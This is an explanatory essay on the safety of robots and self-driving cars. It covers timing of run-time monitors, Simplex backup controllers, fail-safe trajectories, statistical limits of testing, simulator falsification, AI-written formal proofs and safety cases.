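A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. To measure the delay, researchers need a record of when the problem began, which Wang and colleagues call a "ground-truthed event clock". A simulator can record this moment exactly, but on a real robot it may be unclear when, for example, a tyre began to lose its grip.

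The checks also take time. ModelPlex does the difficult logical work in advance, and the time to evaluate the final formula grows only in proportion to its length. But allowing for sensor error can make the formula much longer. For an obstacle-avoiding robot, the formula had 275 operations when it allowed for imprecise motors and 10,980 when it allowed for sensor error, partly because the program that simplifies formulas timed out.

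In CIRCA, a monitor needs its own place in the timetable. The conveyor arm in the earlier example checks the belt every 6 seconds, and the interval must stay below 7. If the timetable has no idle time, a monitor that takes half a second lengthens the interval to 6.5 seconds, which is still safe. A monitor that takes a full second lengthens it to 7, and the arm is no longer guaranteed to catch every part. The designer could move the monitor to the tasks that CIRCA runs only in spare time, but then there would be no limit on how long a problem could go unnoticed.

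## Switching to another plan in time

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot has to hand control to a backup while the backup can still prevent the failure. If a danger begins just after a check, the monitor can't detect it until the next one. The handover then takes time, and so does the backup's own response. Let p be the longest time the monitor can take to raise the alarm, h the longest time for the handover, b the longest time the backup needs to remove the danger, and d the shortest time in which the danger can lead to failure. The switch comes in time if:

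p + h + b < d

This is CIRCA's preemption rule with the handover added.

The robot in the earlier braking example travels at 2 metres per second and needs 3 metres to stop, including 1 metre before its brakes take hold. Suppose a monitor checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.2 seconds, and switching to the braking plan takes another 0.1 seconds. The robot can travel 0.6 metres in that time, so the monitor must trigger the switch whenever the distance is 3.6 metres or less. With a threshold of 3 metres, the robot could pass one check at 3.01 metres and have only 2.41 metres left when the braking plan took over. It would hit the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second.

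The figure of 3.6 metres assumes a constant speed until the backup takes over. If a faulty main controller accelerated the robot at 1 metre per second squared during those 0.3 seconds, the robot would reach 2.3 metres per second and need 4.44 metres in total. The designer has to allow for this because an alarm may mean that the main controller is malfunctioning.

### Changing plans in CIRCA

CIRCA also switches plans when nothing is wrong, because each plan covers only one phase of a task. In an example from Musliner and colleagues, the robot arm fills a box and then moves it to a second conveyor. Moving the box has its own timetable, which the real-time subsystem loads when the box is full.

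The robot switches only in a state that both plans can handle, such as when a mobile robot has halted at a doorway. The planner must also divide the task so that the robot can stay in such a state, or keep returning to one, for as long as necessary. The next plan then has no deadline. The conveyor arm can't keep the end of the belt empty, because parts keep arriving, but it empties it again after each part. If the new plan isn't ready one time the end is empty, the arm can switch a later time.

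Switching between two safe timetables can leave too long a gap between checks. The arm must check the belt at intervals of less than 7 seconds. Suppose its last check under the old timetable is 5 seconds before the switch, and its first under the new one is 3 seconds after. The gap is then 8 seconds, so a part that arrives just after the old timetable's last check could fall. Checking immediately before the switch that the belt is empty would prevent this, provided the new timetable schedules another check less than 7 seconds later.

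An aircraft can't stop in midair to wait for its next plan. At altitude, it can circle until the plan is ready, as long as it has fuel. Just above the runway, it may have to climb before it can circle. If the current plan doesn't include that climb, the planner may not compute it in time.

Preparing the climb in advance would avoid this. Musliner and colleagues expected significant benefits from storing finished timetables for reuse, but their paper covered only how to produce them. A stored plan would eliminate the planning time, but the system would still have to reach a state the plan can handle.

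### A simple backup for a complex controller

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, in which a backup controller is ready before the main one starts. The main controller performs well and normally runs the machine, but it may be too complicated to verify and may make wrong decisions. The backup is simpler and has been verified. A switching program, which must also be verified, selects which controller runs the machine. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

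The switching program only has to check whether the backup could still recover after the machine carried out the main controller's command, not whether the command is a good one. The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can recover. For the braking robot, this region contains every combination of speed and free distance that leaves enough room to stop. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 3 metres to stop, so a free distance of 3 metres is on the boundary of the region. At 1 metre per second, it needs only 1 metre, so 3 metres is well inside.

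The program must switch before the robot leaves the region. At each check, it determines which states the robot could reach under the main controller before the backup could take over, and it keeps the main controller running only if all those states are recoverable. This rule gives the trigger distance of 4.44 metres for the controller that might accelerate.

A larger recoverable region gives the main controller more freedom, so Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013), who applied Simplex to networked control systems, designed the backup to make this region as large as possible. The main controller could use any design as long as the machine stayed inside the region. Engineers can calculate the region in advance or, as in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), calculate the reachable states while the machine is running.

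The region depends on how the machine behaves, so a physical fault can invalidate it. If the braking robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared on a wet floor, it needs 5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. An alarm at 3.6 metres would come too late, even if the software worked correctly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha therefore developed RSimplex, which adds a monitor for such uncertainty and a backup designed to tolerate faults.

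In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. The Boeing 777 paired a new, sophisticated flight controller with a secondary one based on the older 747. Around 2000, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute designed a backup controller for landing an F-16 automatically. ASTM later published F3269, a standard for using run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex software.

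The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, in service since 2014, works on a similar principle, with the pilot as the main controller. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain map. Just before it would be too late to recover, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The manoeuvre ends in a climb, so it doesn't need to bring the aircraft to a halt.

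Classic Simplex requires engineers to prove that the backup controller is safe in every state in its region, which is difficult for some of the most capable controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The robot then needs a safe backup only for its present situation.

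### Plans with a safe ending

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, apply a similar idea to self-driving cars. Any planner, including one based on machine learning, may propose a route for the next few seconds. Before the car follows it, a separate program looks for a fail-safe trajectory, a path that branches off the proposed route and brings the car to a stop in a safe place. The car accepts the new plan only if:

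- the first part of the route avoids every position that other road users could legally occupy,
- the fail-safe trajectory continues smoothly from that part and also avoids those positions until the car has stopped, and
- the program finishes both checks before the new plan is due to start.

If a new plan is not accepted, the car keeps following its last accepted plan. If no new plan is accepted before the first part of that plan ends, the car carries out its fail-safe trajectory.

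For the braking robot, such a plan could be to drive on for 0.3 seconds and then brake. The robot would need 3.6 metres of free space to accept this plan, the same distance as before, but it wouldn't depend on an alarm arriving in time. If the planner crashes or takes too long, the robot brakes when the 0.3 seconds are over, because braking is already part of its plan.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff outline a proof that the car stays safe. The car starts at rest and stays there until it accepts a plan with a safe ending. At each later step, it either accepts another such plan or continues with the one it has, so if it is safe at one step, it is also safe at the next.

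The proof depends on the predictions of where other road users could go. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) limits these predictions to legal behaviour, because a car that allowed for everything others could physically do could not even pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road.

The program starts with every physically possible movement of other vehicles and removes those that break certain traffic rules, such as driving backwards or changing into a lane for oncoming traffic. Leaving out a rule means the program removes fewer movements, so the car becomes more cautious but not less safe.

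If another driver breaks one of these rules, the program adds that behaviour to its predictions and looks for a new fail-safe trajectory. There may not be one, because the car accepted its existing plan on the assumption that the driver would obey the rule. Safety also depends on the car's sensors detecting other road users and on the car following its planned path closely enough. Pek and Althoff suggest treating obstacles as larger than they are to allow for steering and speed errors.

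### Results in traffic and on a test track

Pek and colleagues tested the method on traffic recorded from a BMW. In one recording, the car had to turn left across the path of oncoming vehicles and give way to a cyclist. For about 3 seconds, the program couldn't rule out a collision, so it rejected the proposed turns and the car followed a fail-safe trajectory that stopped before the intersection. Once the cyclist had passed, a new plan passed the checks, and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

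In a second recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The first plan the program accepted ended with the car staying behind him. The program rejected the next three proposals, so the car slowed down and let him cross. This success depended on the researchers having relaxed the rules for this pedestrian so that the predictions included him crossing illegally.

They repeated both scenarios with three route planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The car never collided, whichever planner it used, but with the one that ignored other road users it braked at up to 6 metres per second squared at the intersection. The computation took 177 milliseconds on average, while the car considered a new plan every 600 milliseconds. Because the traffic was recorded, other road users could not react to the simulated car's movements.

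Pek and Althoff also carried out 127 experiments with a real BMW. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made it swerve from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle, then braked and stopped directly in front of it. In two other scenarios, it swerved around a foam pedestrian and a simulated vehicle that had cut in. The checks in these three scenarios took 13 to 26 milliseconds, and the car stayed safe in all 127 experiments.

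The fail-safe trajectory in these tests started at the last moment when the program could still guarantee an escape, which Pek and Althoff call the time-to-react. They chose this moment because designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as possible, but this leaves little room for error. The car stopped directly in front of the dummy. They had allowed 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, and at 10 metres per second, a further delay of 0.1 seconds would carry the car another metre.

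To find out how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times and treated the driver's current steering and speed as the proposed plan. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 percent) found no fail-safe trajectory. The table shows the reasons, with numbers calculated from the reported percentages.

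| Reason | Failed checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rule missing from the predictions | 33 | No |
| Program failed to find an existing solution | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the map | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions would have been unnecessary. The longest of these would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent, which Pek and Althoff believe passengers would not have noticed immediately. Adding the missing right-of-way rules could remove many of these false alarms, but each rule adds an assumption about how people drive.

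*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses fail-safe trajectories in a system that chooses between several driving behaviours. Each behaviour has to supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, which the system can switch to if the plan fails or becomes too risky.

### Late switches and wrong starting states

In their 2026 review of the safety of learned world models, Wang and colleagues describe two ways a switch can fail even though the backup has passed its checks. In the first, the alarm is correct but comes after the robot has left the region where engineers verified the backup. The backup may still succeed, but the guarantee no longer applies.

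The second failure occurs when the backup starts from a different state than the one that was checked. Suppose a program has verified that a car travelling at 8 metres per second can stop within 8 metres by decelerating at 4 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 8.5 metres per second when the backup takes over, it needs just over 9 metres. The controller's internal state can also differ. For example, a backup that starts with an outdated estimate of the car's position may steer around an obstacle too late.

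A learned world model can help detect that something is wrong, but detecting a problem doesn't show that the robot can recover from it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which differences between a model's predictions and observations revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. They point out that neither this experiment nor the other work they discuss demonstrates the whole sequence of detecting a problem, switching plans in time, and preventing harm.

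The main controller and its safety check may also share a fault, like the failure to detect red cars in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that safety layers use partly independent sensors and models. For example, a separate distance sensor could detect a car that the vision software missed.

Even a successful switch can make the world model less accurate later if the robot learns from its experience. Suppose the main controller proposes driving towards a wall, and the backup brakes instead. If the robot logs the proposed action with the actual result, the log will pair driving towards a wall with stopping safely. A world model trained on this log could learn that driving towards walls is harmless. To prevent this, the robot has to record the action it carried out. It can pair the proposed action with the result only if the model is meant to predict the behaviour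 of the main controller and backup together.

### Switching back and forth

After a backup has removed the immediate danger, the main controller may take over again and recreate it. In Pek and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, a car whose planner ignored other road users kept switching between that planner's routes and fail-safe trajectories. It still averaged 6.36 metres per second, compared with 6.09 with their usual planner, so repeated switching doesn't necessarily slow a car down.

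Switching back and forth can still be uncomfortable or wear out the brakes. It can also be unsafe if engineers have tested the two controllers only separately, because controllers that each keep a machine steady can make its movements grow if they alternate at the wrong moments. Pek and colleagues' method avoids this danger in principle, because the car can return to the main planner only with a new plan that has passed the full check. In a Simplex system, every switch in either direction must likewise leave the machine in the recoverable region.

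A designer can reduce the number of switches by making the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. The braking robot might switch to its backup when the obstacle is 3.6 metres away and switch back only when the obstacle is at least 5 metres away. If the obstacle never moves, the robot will wait in front of it until another plan takes the robot elsewhere.

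### The cost of caution and the safety of stopping

Allowing for slower checks or a longer handover makes a switch safer but limits what the robot can do. With the original half-second delay and a 4-metre sensor range, the braking robot could travel at up to 2.37 metres per second. The extra 0.3 seconds lower that limit to about 2.14 metres per second, even if the backup is never needed. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting false alarms and task success alongside successful recoveries.

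Stopping can be dangerous, as in the earlier example of a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway. Pek and colleagues require fail-safe trajectories to end in designated safe areas, so the car at the intersection had to either stop before entering it or finish its turn. The car needs a map that shows where stopping is forbidden, and an error in the map could make its fail-safe trajectory end somewhere unsafe.

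A safe stopping place doesn't protect the car from a driver following too closely. When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's program ignores vehicles behind the car, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. But in their recording, the most common reason for a justified intervention was that the human driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. If a self-driving car brakes hard in front of such a driver because of a false alarm, it may cause a crash for which the other driver is legally responsible.

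Pek and Althoff's definition of a safe state could also apply to machines that can't stop, because it requires only that the vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely, even while moving. An aircraft's backup plan could therefore end with it circling, as long as a landing plan was ready before the fuel ran out.

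## The work of testing the model, and how much can be automated

The planners, monitors and backup controllers described so far rely on assumptions that a designer has to supply, such as how soon a part can fall or how hard a car can brake. Computers can now do much of the work of deriving a safe controller from these assumptions. Someone still has to check the assumptions against the real world, and that can take more testing than anyone can carry out.

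### What a designer has to supply

The table lists the information CIRCA's planner needs and what the planner derives from each item, using the conveyor arm as the example.

| The designer supplies | Conveyor example | CIRCA works out |
|---|---|---|
| Possible changes | A part can arrive, and a waiting part can fall | Which states the world can reach under a plan |
| Minimum delays | A part stays for at least 10 seconds | How often the robot must check the belt |
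| Worst-case execution times | Checking for a part and gripping it takes at most 3 seconds | Whether the actions finish in time and fit into a timetable |
| Reliability of sensors and actions | The camera detects every part and the gripper never misses | Nothing, because the planner assumes success |
| Failure conditions | A part on the floor counts as a failure | Which changes the robot must prevent |

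The designer also has to list the states in which the robot might start. CIRCA uses almost all of these facts without checking them, since it doesn't learn minimum delays and can calculate them only for particular tasks.

An engineer can measure the arm's speed in a laboratory, but a minimum delay is harder to check because it depends on where the robot will work. Items missing from the list are the hardest to find because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. The aircraft's fuel was apparently one such item in the landing-gear trials.

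*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) argues that the main reason to drive self-driving cars on public roads during development is to find such gaps. Test drivers may come across vandalised signs, unusual road users, or traffic patterns caused by the car. Koopman and his co-authors expect this search never to end, because the world keeps changing.

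### What 300 observations can show

Suppose a designer wants to check Musliner and Durfee's example of a fact learned from experience, that no green light lasts less than 5 seconds. The designer times 300 green lights and finds none shorter. If a fraction F of all green lights were shorter, the probability of seeing none of them in n observations would be:

(1 − F)ⁿ

For F = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.049. The designer can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of green lights are too short. A vehicle that crosses 100 intersections a day could still meet one short green light a day on average.

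The number of observations needed for a confidence level C is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

After F observations without an exception, the upper bound on the exception rate is about 3/F at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such observations, and one in a million takes about 3 million. CIRCA's proofs assume a rate of zero, which no number of observations can establish.

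The formula also requires the observations to be independent and to come from the same source as later cases. If the designer timed one light 300 times at midday, they would learn little about other lights, or about the same light at night. They could learn more by inspecting the timer that controls the light than by watching the light, as long as the timer works.

### Failure rates too low to measure

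*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

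Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take even longer. If the true rate matched the human one, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

These figures are based on the assumptions that every mile carries the same risk and that the tested car stays the same. Koopman and his colleagues argue that the second assumption fails in practice. If testing reveals a fault, engineers have to change the software, which could introduce another fault, so the count of miles has to start again. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until very many self-driving cars are on the road.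 A large fleet collects miles quickly, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

The problem is worse for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years.

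Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. If that chance changed during a flight, engineers would need even more tests. Faster testing helps only when a system receives few inputs. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight controller, however, receives at least ten inputs a second.

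They also examined two ways to reduce the testing. Engineers can repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. This helps most if the versions fail independently, but Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently.

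Later researchers tried to avoid measuring how failures overlap. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, build on an approach that pairs a highly reliable system with a second one that engineers analyse to try to show it has no faults. The pair fails only if the first system fails and the second contains a fault. Suppose the first fails on one occasion in 10,000, and engineers put the chance of any fault in the second at one in 1,000. The chance of both is then one in 10 million. But the figure for the second system is a judgement about the quality of the analysis, and it would be too low if the analysis used a wrong minimum delay.

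In their 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli wrote that experiments cannot settle whether formal verification or fault tolerance works better for life-critical systems, so engineers have to choose by extrapolation or other reasoning. A later NASA page on formal methods, for which Butler was responsible, goes further and concludes that engineers must use formal methods for these systems because nobody can measure such low failure rates.

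### Generating and checking decisions

CIRCA automatically builds a controller from the facts. The designer can also use its proofs to see which facts to check most carefully. For example, the proof for the traffic light doesn't use the minimum duration of green, so an error in that number would not make the crossing unsafe.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) automate a different step, checking the program that makes a robot's high-level decisions. They do not describe how the world behaves. The program keeps explicit lists of goals, plans and beliefs, where a belief is any information it holds about the world, true or false. A model checker supplies every possible combination of incoming information, follows every course the program could take, and reports any that breaks a stated rule.

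One example is a robot that searches for earthquake survivors. Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. But someone may still be buried where the sensors can't detect them.

In a second example, they tried to verify that a satellite would always return to its path after a fault. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs. For instance, if the satellite received a message to change position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, it could try to move to two places at once. They also verified that a program for an unmanned aircraft followed three aviation rules, including turning right when another aircraft approaches head-on.

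Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that no model of the real world can be exact, so designers should prove that a robot never knowingly chooses a dangerous action. This approach separates bad decisions from bad information and leaves other methods to check whether the information is accurate.

Much of the difficulty for a robot with deadlines lies in that second part. Suppose the vehicle at the intersection starts to cross only if it believes crossing is safe, and it forms this belief whenever it detects green or yellow. The program would pass the check, even though starting on yellow is unsafe. To rule this out, the designer has to add an assumption about how long yellow lasts. The method allows such assumptions, but someone has to justify them separately.

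### Searching a simulator for failures

Falsification is an automated search for conditions that make a simulated system fail. After each run, a computer measures how close the system came to breaking a safety rule, then changes the conditions to bring the system closer to failure.

For example, suppose a designer lets the conveyor arm check the belt every 7.01 seconds, slightly over the limit, and each part stays for exactly 10 seconds. If a part arrives t seconds after a check, the arm grips it 10.01 − t seconds after it arrives. The arm is too late only if the part arrives within a hundredth of a second after a check. About one random arrival in 700 does, so 300 random tests would miss the fault about 65 percent of the time. A search would measure how much time the arm had to spare in each test. Because that time shrinks as the part arrives sooner after the check, the search would keep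 moving the arrival earlier until the part fell.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the events that led to it were more probable.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that the basic method often kept finding the same kinds of failure, including crashes the tested car couldn't have avoided. The paper's improved version also rewarded the program for crashes in which the car had behaved improperly and for crashes unlike those already found. This produced a wider and more useful range of failures.

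People still have to build the simulator, define failure, estimate how likely each disturbance is, and decide which failures to fix. If the simulator always places parts 10 inches apart, no search will find the failure that occurs when a worker puts an extra part in a gap. A search that finds no failures may also have stopped too soon, so it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

Engineers can make simulators more realistic by adding what they find on the road. Koopman and his co-authors describe projects that record difficult traffic situations, replay them in simulation and vary the details at random. Each new surprise can become a test and may also show that the simulator needs more detail.

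### Learning delays from data

Musliner and Durfee expected that learning could be key to supplying minimum delays. The simplest method is to use the shortest delay on record. If the next delay comes from the same source as n earlier ones, it has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of being shorter than all of them. After 300 arrivals on the conveyor, that chance is at most about 0.3 percent.

But the arm relies on the minimum every time a part arrives. There is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the next 300 parts will stay for less time than any of the first 300, because the shortest of all 600 stays is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first.

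A designer can subtract a safety margin from the record, but can't tell from the data how large the margin must be. Similarly, the robot-arm models described earlier fitted every recording until new controllers moved the arm differently.

Data are more useful for checking a calculated delay than for replacing it. If the designer has calculated a delay of 10 seconds, a single part that arrives in 8 seconds shows that an assumption is wrong. The robot can keep checking for such exceptions while it operates, but the first one may come too late to prevent a failure.

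### Machine-written proofs

Until recently, formally proving software correct took too much work for most projects. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI models can now write such proofs. If a model makes a mistake, a small separate program called a proof checker rejects the proof, and the model has to try again.

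Progress since then has been rapid. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) applies the same ability to existing software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed in large numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes.

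OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested code crash. Unlike 300 observations of a traffic light, these proofs cover every case within their limits. They run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

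EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes those limits. The proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, on a model of a particular type of processor and operating system. They establish that a program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program that meets this standard can still give a wrong answer if its internal checks don't detect the error. The proofs also don't limit how long a program can take to finish, so they don't supply the worst-case execution times that a robot needs.

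Suppose Claude proved that a planner's code always applies the rule P + C < d correctly. This would eliminate a dangerous kind of error, but the designer would still have to supply d, the minimum delay. If that number were too high, a part could fall even though every line of code was correct. Engineers can prove that a program has no memory errors because these depend only on the program and the computer, which they can describe very precisely. How long a part stays on the belt depends on the belt and the people around it, which they can't describe as precisely.

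Even a proof about software can establish less than it seems to. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work exposed a real bug and took only one to two times as long as writing the VEIL paper. But a mistake in the definitions underlying the proof had weakened one of the theorems. A proof checker will accept a theorem that is weaker than intended, so people have to check what the theorem means. Succinct found most of the project's problems only after building a tool for reviewing the work.

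### What a safety case has to contain

Designers also need to show that their combined evidence is good enough. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The guidance has eight stages, and designers return to earlier ones whenever later work reveals a new hazard.

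The first stage is to define what the robot will do by itself and in what conditions. If the description of an office mentions only "walls" and "doors", the designer may overlook that lidar can fail to detect translucent walls and doors. The description of a pedestrian area for a shuttle bus needs to list children and adults separately. But too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse.

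Designers then describe the situations that could arise in these conditions. Experienced reviewers check the descriptions, and designers can compare them with records from robots already at work. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a complete list is impossible for an open environment such as a city street. If a dangerous situation is missing from the list, nobody will have assessed it or prepared a response.

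The middle stages cover hazards, rules for safe operation, the design and its possible failures. The designer must also explain how the robot will recognise that it has left its intended conditions and limit the danger when it has. The designer can cite run-time monitors and backup controllers as part of this explanation.

The last stage is verification, by testing, formal proof or both. The designer must justify that the tests cover every safety requirement, a wide enough range of conditions, and rare but dangerous events, and must show that the test site or simulator is similar enough to the real environment. If the designer uses a proof, they must explain why the formal property matches the original safety requirement and why each simplification in the model is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods with caution and combining them with testing. They also require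 a log of what the engineers did, who did it, and what went wrong.

A safety case for the conveyor arm would include the 10-inch spacing between parts, evidence that something enforces it, and the reason no worker can add a part. The guidance sets no minimum number of tests. It can be used only after someone has defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers only the work done before the robot enters service. A safety case can therefore be complete and still contain a wrong minimum delay, but reviewers can at least find that delay and question it.

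### Whether automation reduces the work or moves it

Kleppmann expects that once proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty will move to writing the specification, the statement of what a program is supposed to do. He still considers this progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal verification company Galois, likewise argues that AI can take over the hardest and slowest part of the process.

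Automation would save robot designers the most work when the robot or its surroundings change. After each software update, a computer can repeat a proof or a simulated search, whereas a test fleet would have to drive its test miles again. A designer who learns that the conveyor will run faster can enter the new delay and have CIRCA search for another plan.

The counterargument is that errors in the remaining human work are harder to catch. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof, but no comparable program can reject a minimum delay that does not match the real world. Automation can also spread such an error. Suppose the planner, the simulator and the monitor all read the 10-second delay from the same file. This prevents the inconsistent assumptions that Zou warned about. But if the number is wrong, their results will still be consistent, and the designer may mistake that consistency for evidence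 that the number is right. An independent measurement of the belt would be more useful than another simulated test.

How much work remains after automation depends on where the robot operates. The conveyor task has too many possible states to examine by hand, but its timing depends on a few quantities that an engineer can measure and enforce, so automation removes most of the work. On a city street, much more of the work is finding out what can happen. Proofs that take less effort give engineers more time for that search but don't shorten it.
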